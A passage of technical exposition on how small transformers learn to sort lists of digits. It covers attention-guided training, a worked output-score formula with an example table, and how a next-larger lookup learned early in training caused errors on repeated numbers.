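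A transformer can learn the two-step program if it is trained to follow it. Weiss and colleagues trained another network with an added penalty whenever its attention differed from the program's. On an alphabet of 52 symbols, it reached 99.0% accuracy with attention patterns similar to the intended ones. The network can therefore represent both lookups, but ordinary training led to an easier solution.

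Qi and Zhong worked out a similar solution in detail. They trained a one-head network without feed-forward layers to sort lists of up to ten numbers from 0 to 9, with repeats, and to output all positions at once. The network gave nearly equal attention to every number from 0 to 8, while the weight on the start token increased with the output position. Its output score for a number x at position k was close to

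(k + ½) · x + min(0, a₁ − x) + min(0, a₂ − x) + … + min(0, a_n − x)

where a₁ to a_n are the numbers in the list. Increasing x by 1 adds k + ½ and subtracts 1 for every list item that is at most x. The score therefore rises until more than k items are at or below x, and then falls. For the list 8, 3, 5 and position 1, the output scores are:

| Possible output | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
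| Output score | 4.5 | 5 | 5.5 | 5 | 4.5 | 4 |

The peak is at 5, which belongs in position 1, counting from 0. Each copy of a repeated number adds its own term, so repeats need no special rule.

The attention weights supply the sum and the OV circuit supplies the bent lines, so the OV circuit encodes the order. As in the RASP program, the start token's weight is related to a count. The program computes the number of smaller items from that weight, while the trained network sets the weight according to the position it has to fill. The number 9 got less attention than the others, but this does no harm because its bent line, min(0, 9 − x), is zero for every possible output.

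This network sorted every list in its first test correctly. Qi and Zhong then generated a million more, including many difficult ones, and found two failures.

They also trained a network to sort lists with repeats, producing one number at a time. Next-larger lookup fails on these lists because the number after an 8 may be another 8, and the current number doesn't determine how many eights the head has already produced. The network sorted 98.6% of random lists correctly. Its mistakes typically came where it should have moved on to the next number. For a list of six eights and four nines, it produced seven eights and three nines.

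Its score matrix was fairly even for numbers up to 4, as in the network that outputs everything at once, but for larger numbers it still showed the triangular pattern of next-larger lookup, which had appeared early in training. Qi and Zhong suspect that this lookup is easier to start learning but harder to get right when numbers repeat, and that it kept the network from reaching the better solution. To test this, they gave the head the same query for every current number, so it could no longer compare that number with the others. The loss fell from 0.015 to about 0.0003, and the network sorted all the test lists correctly.
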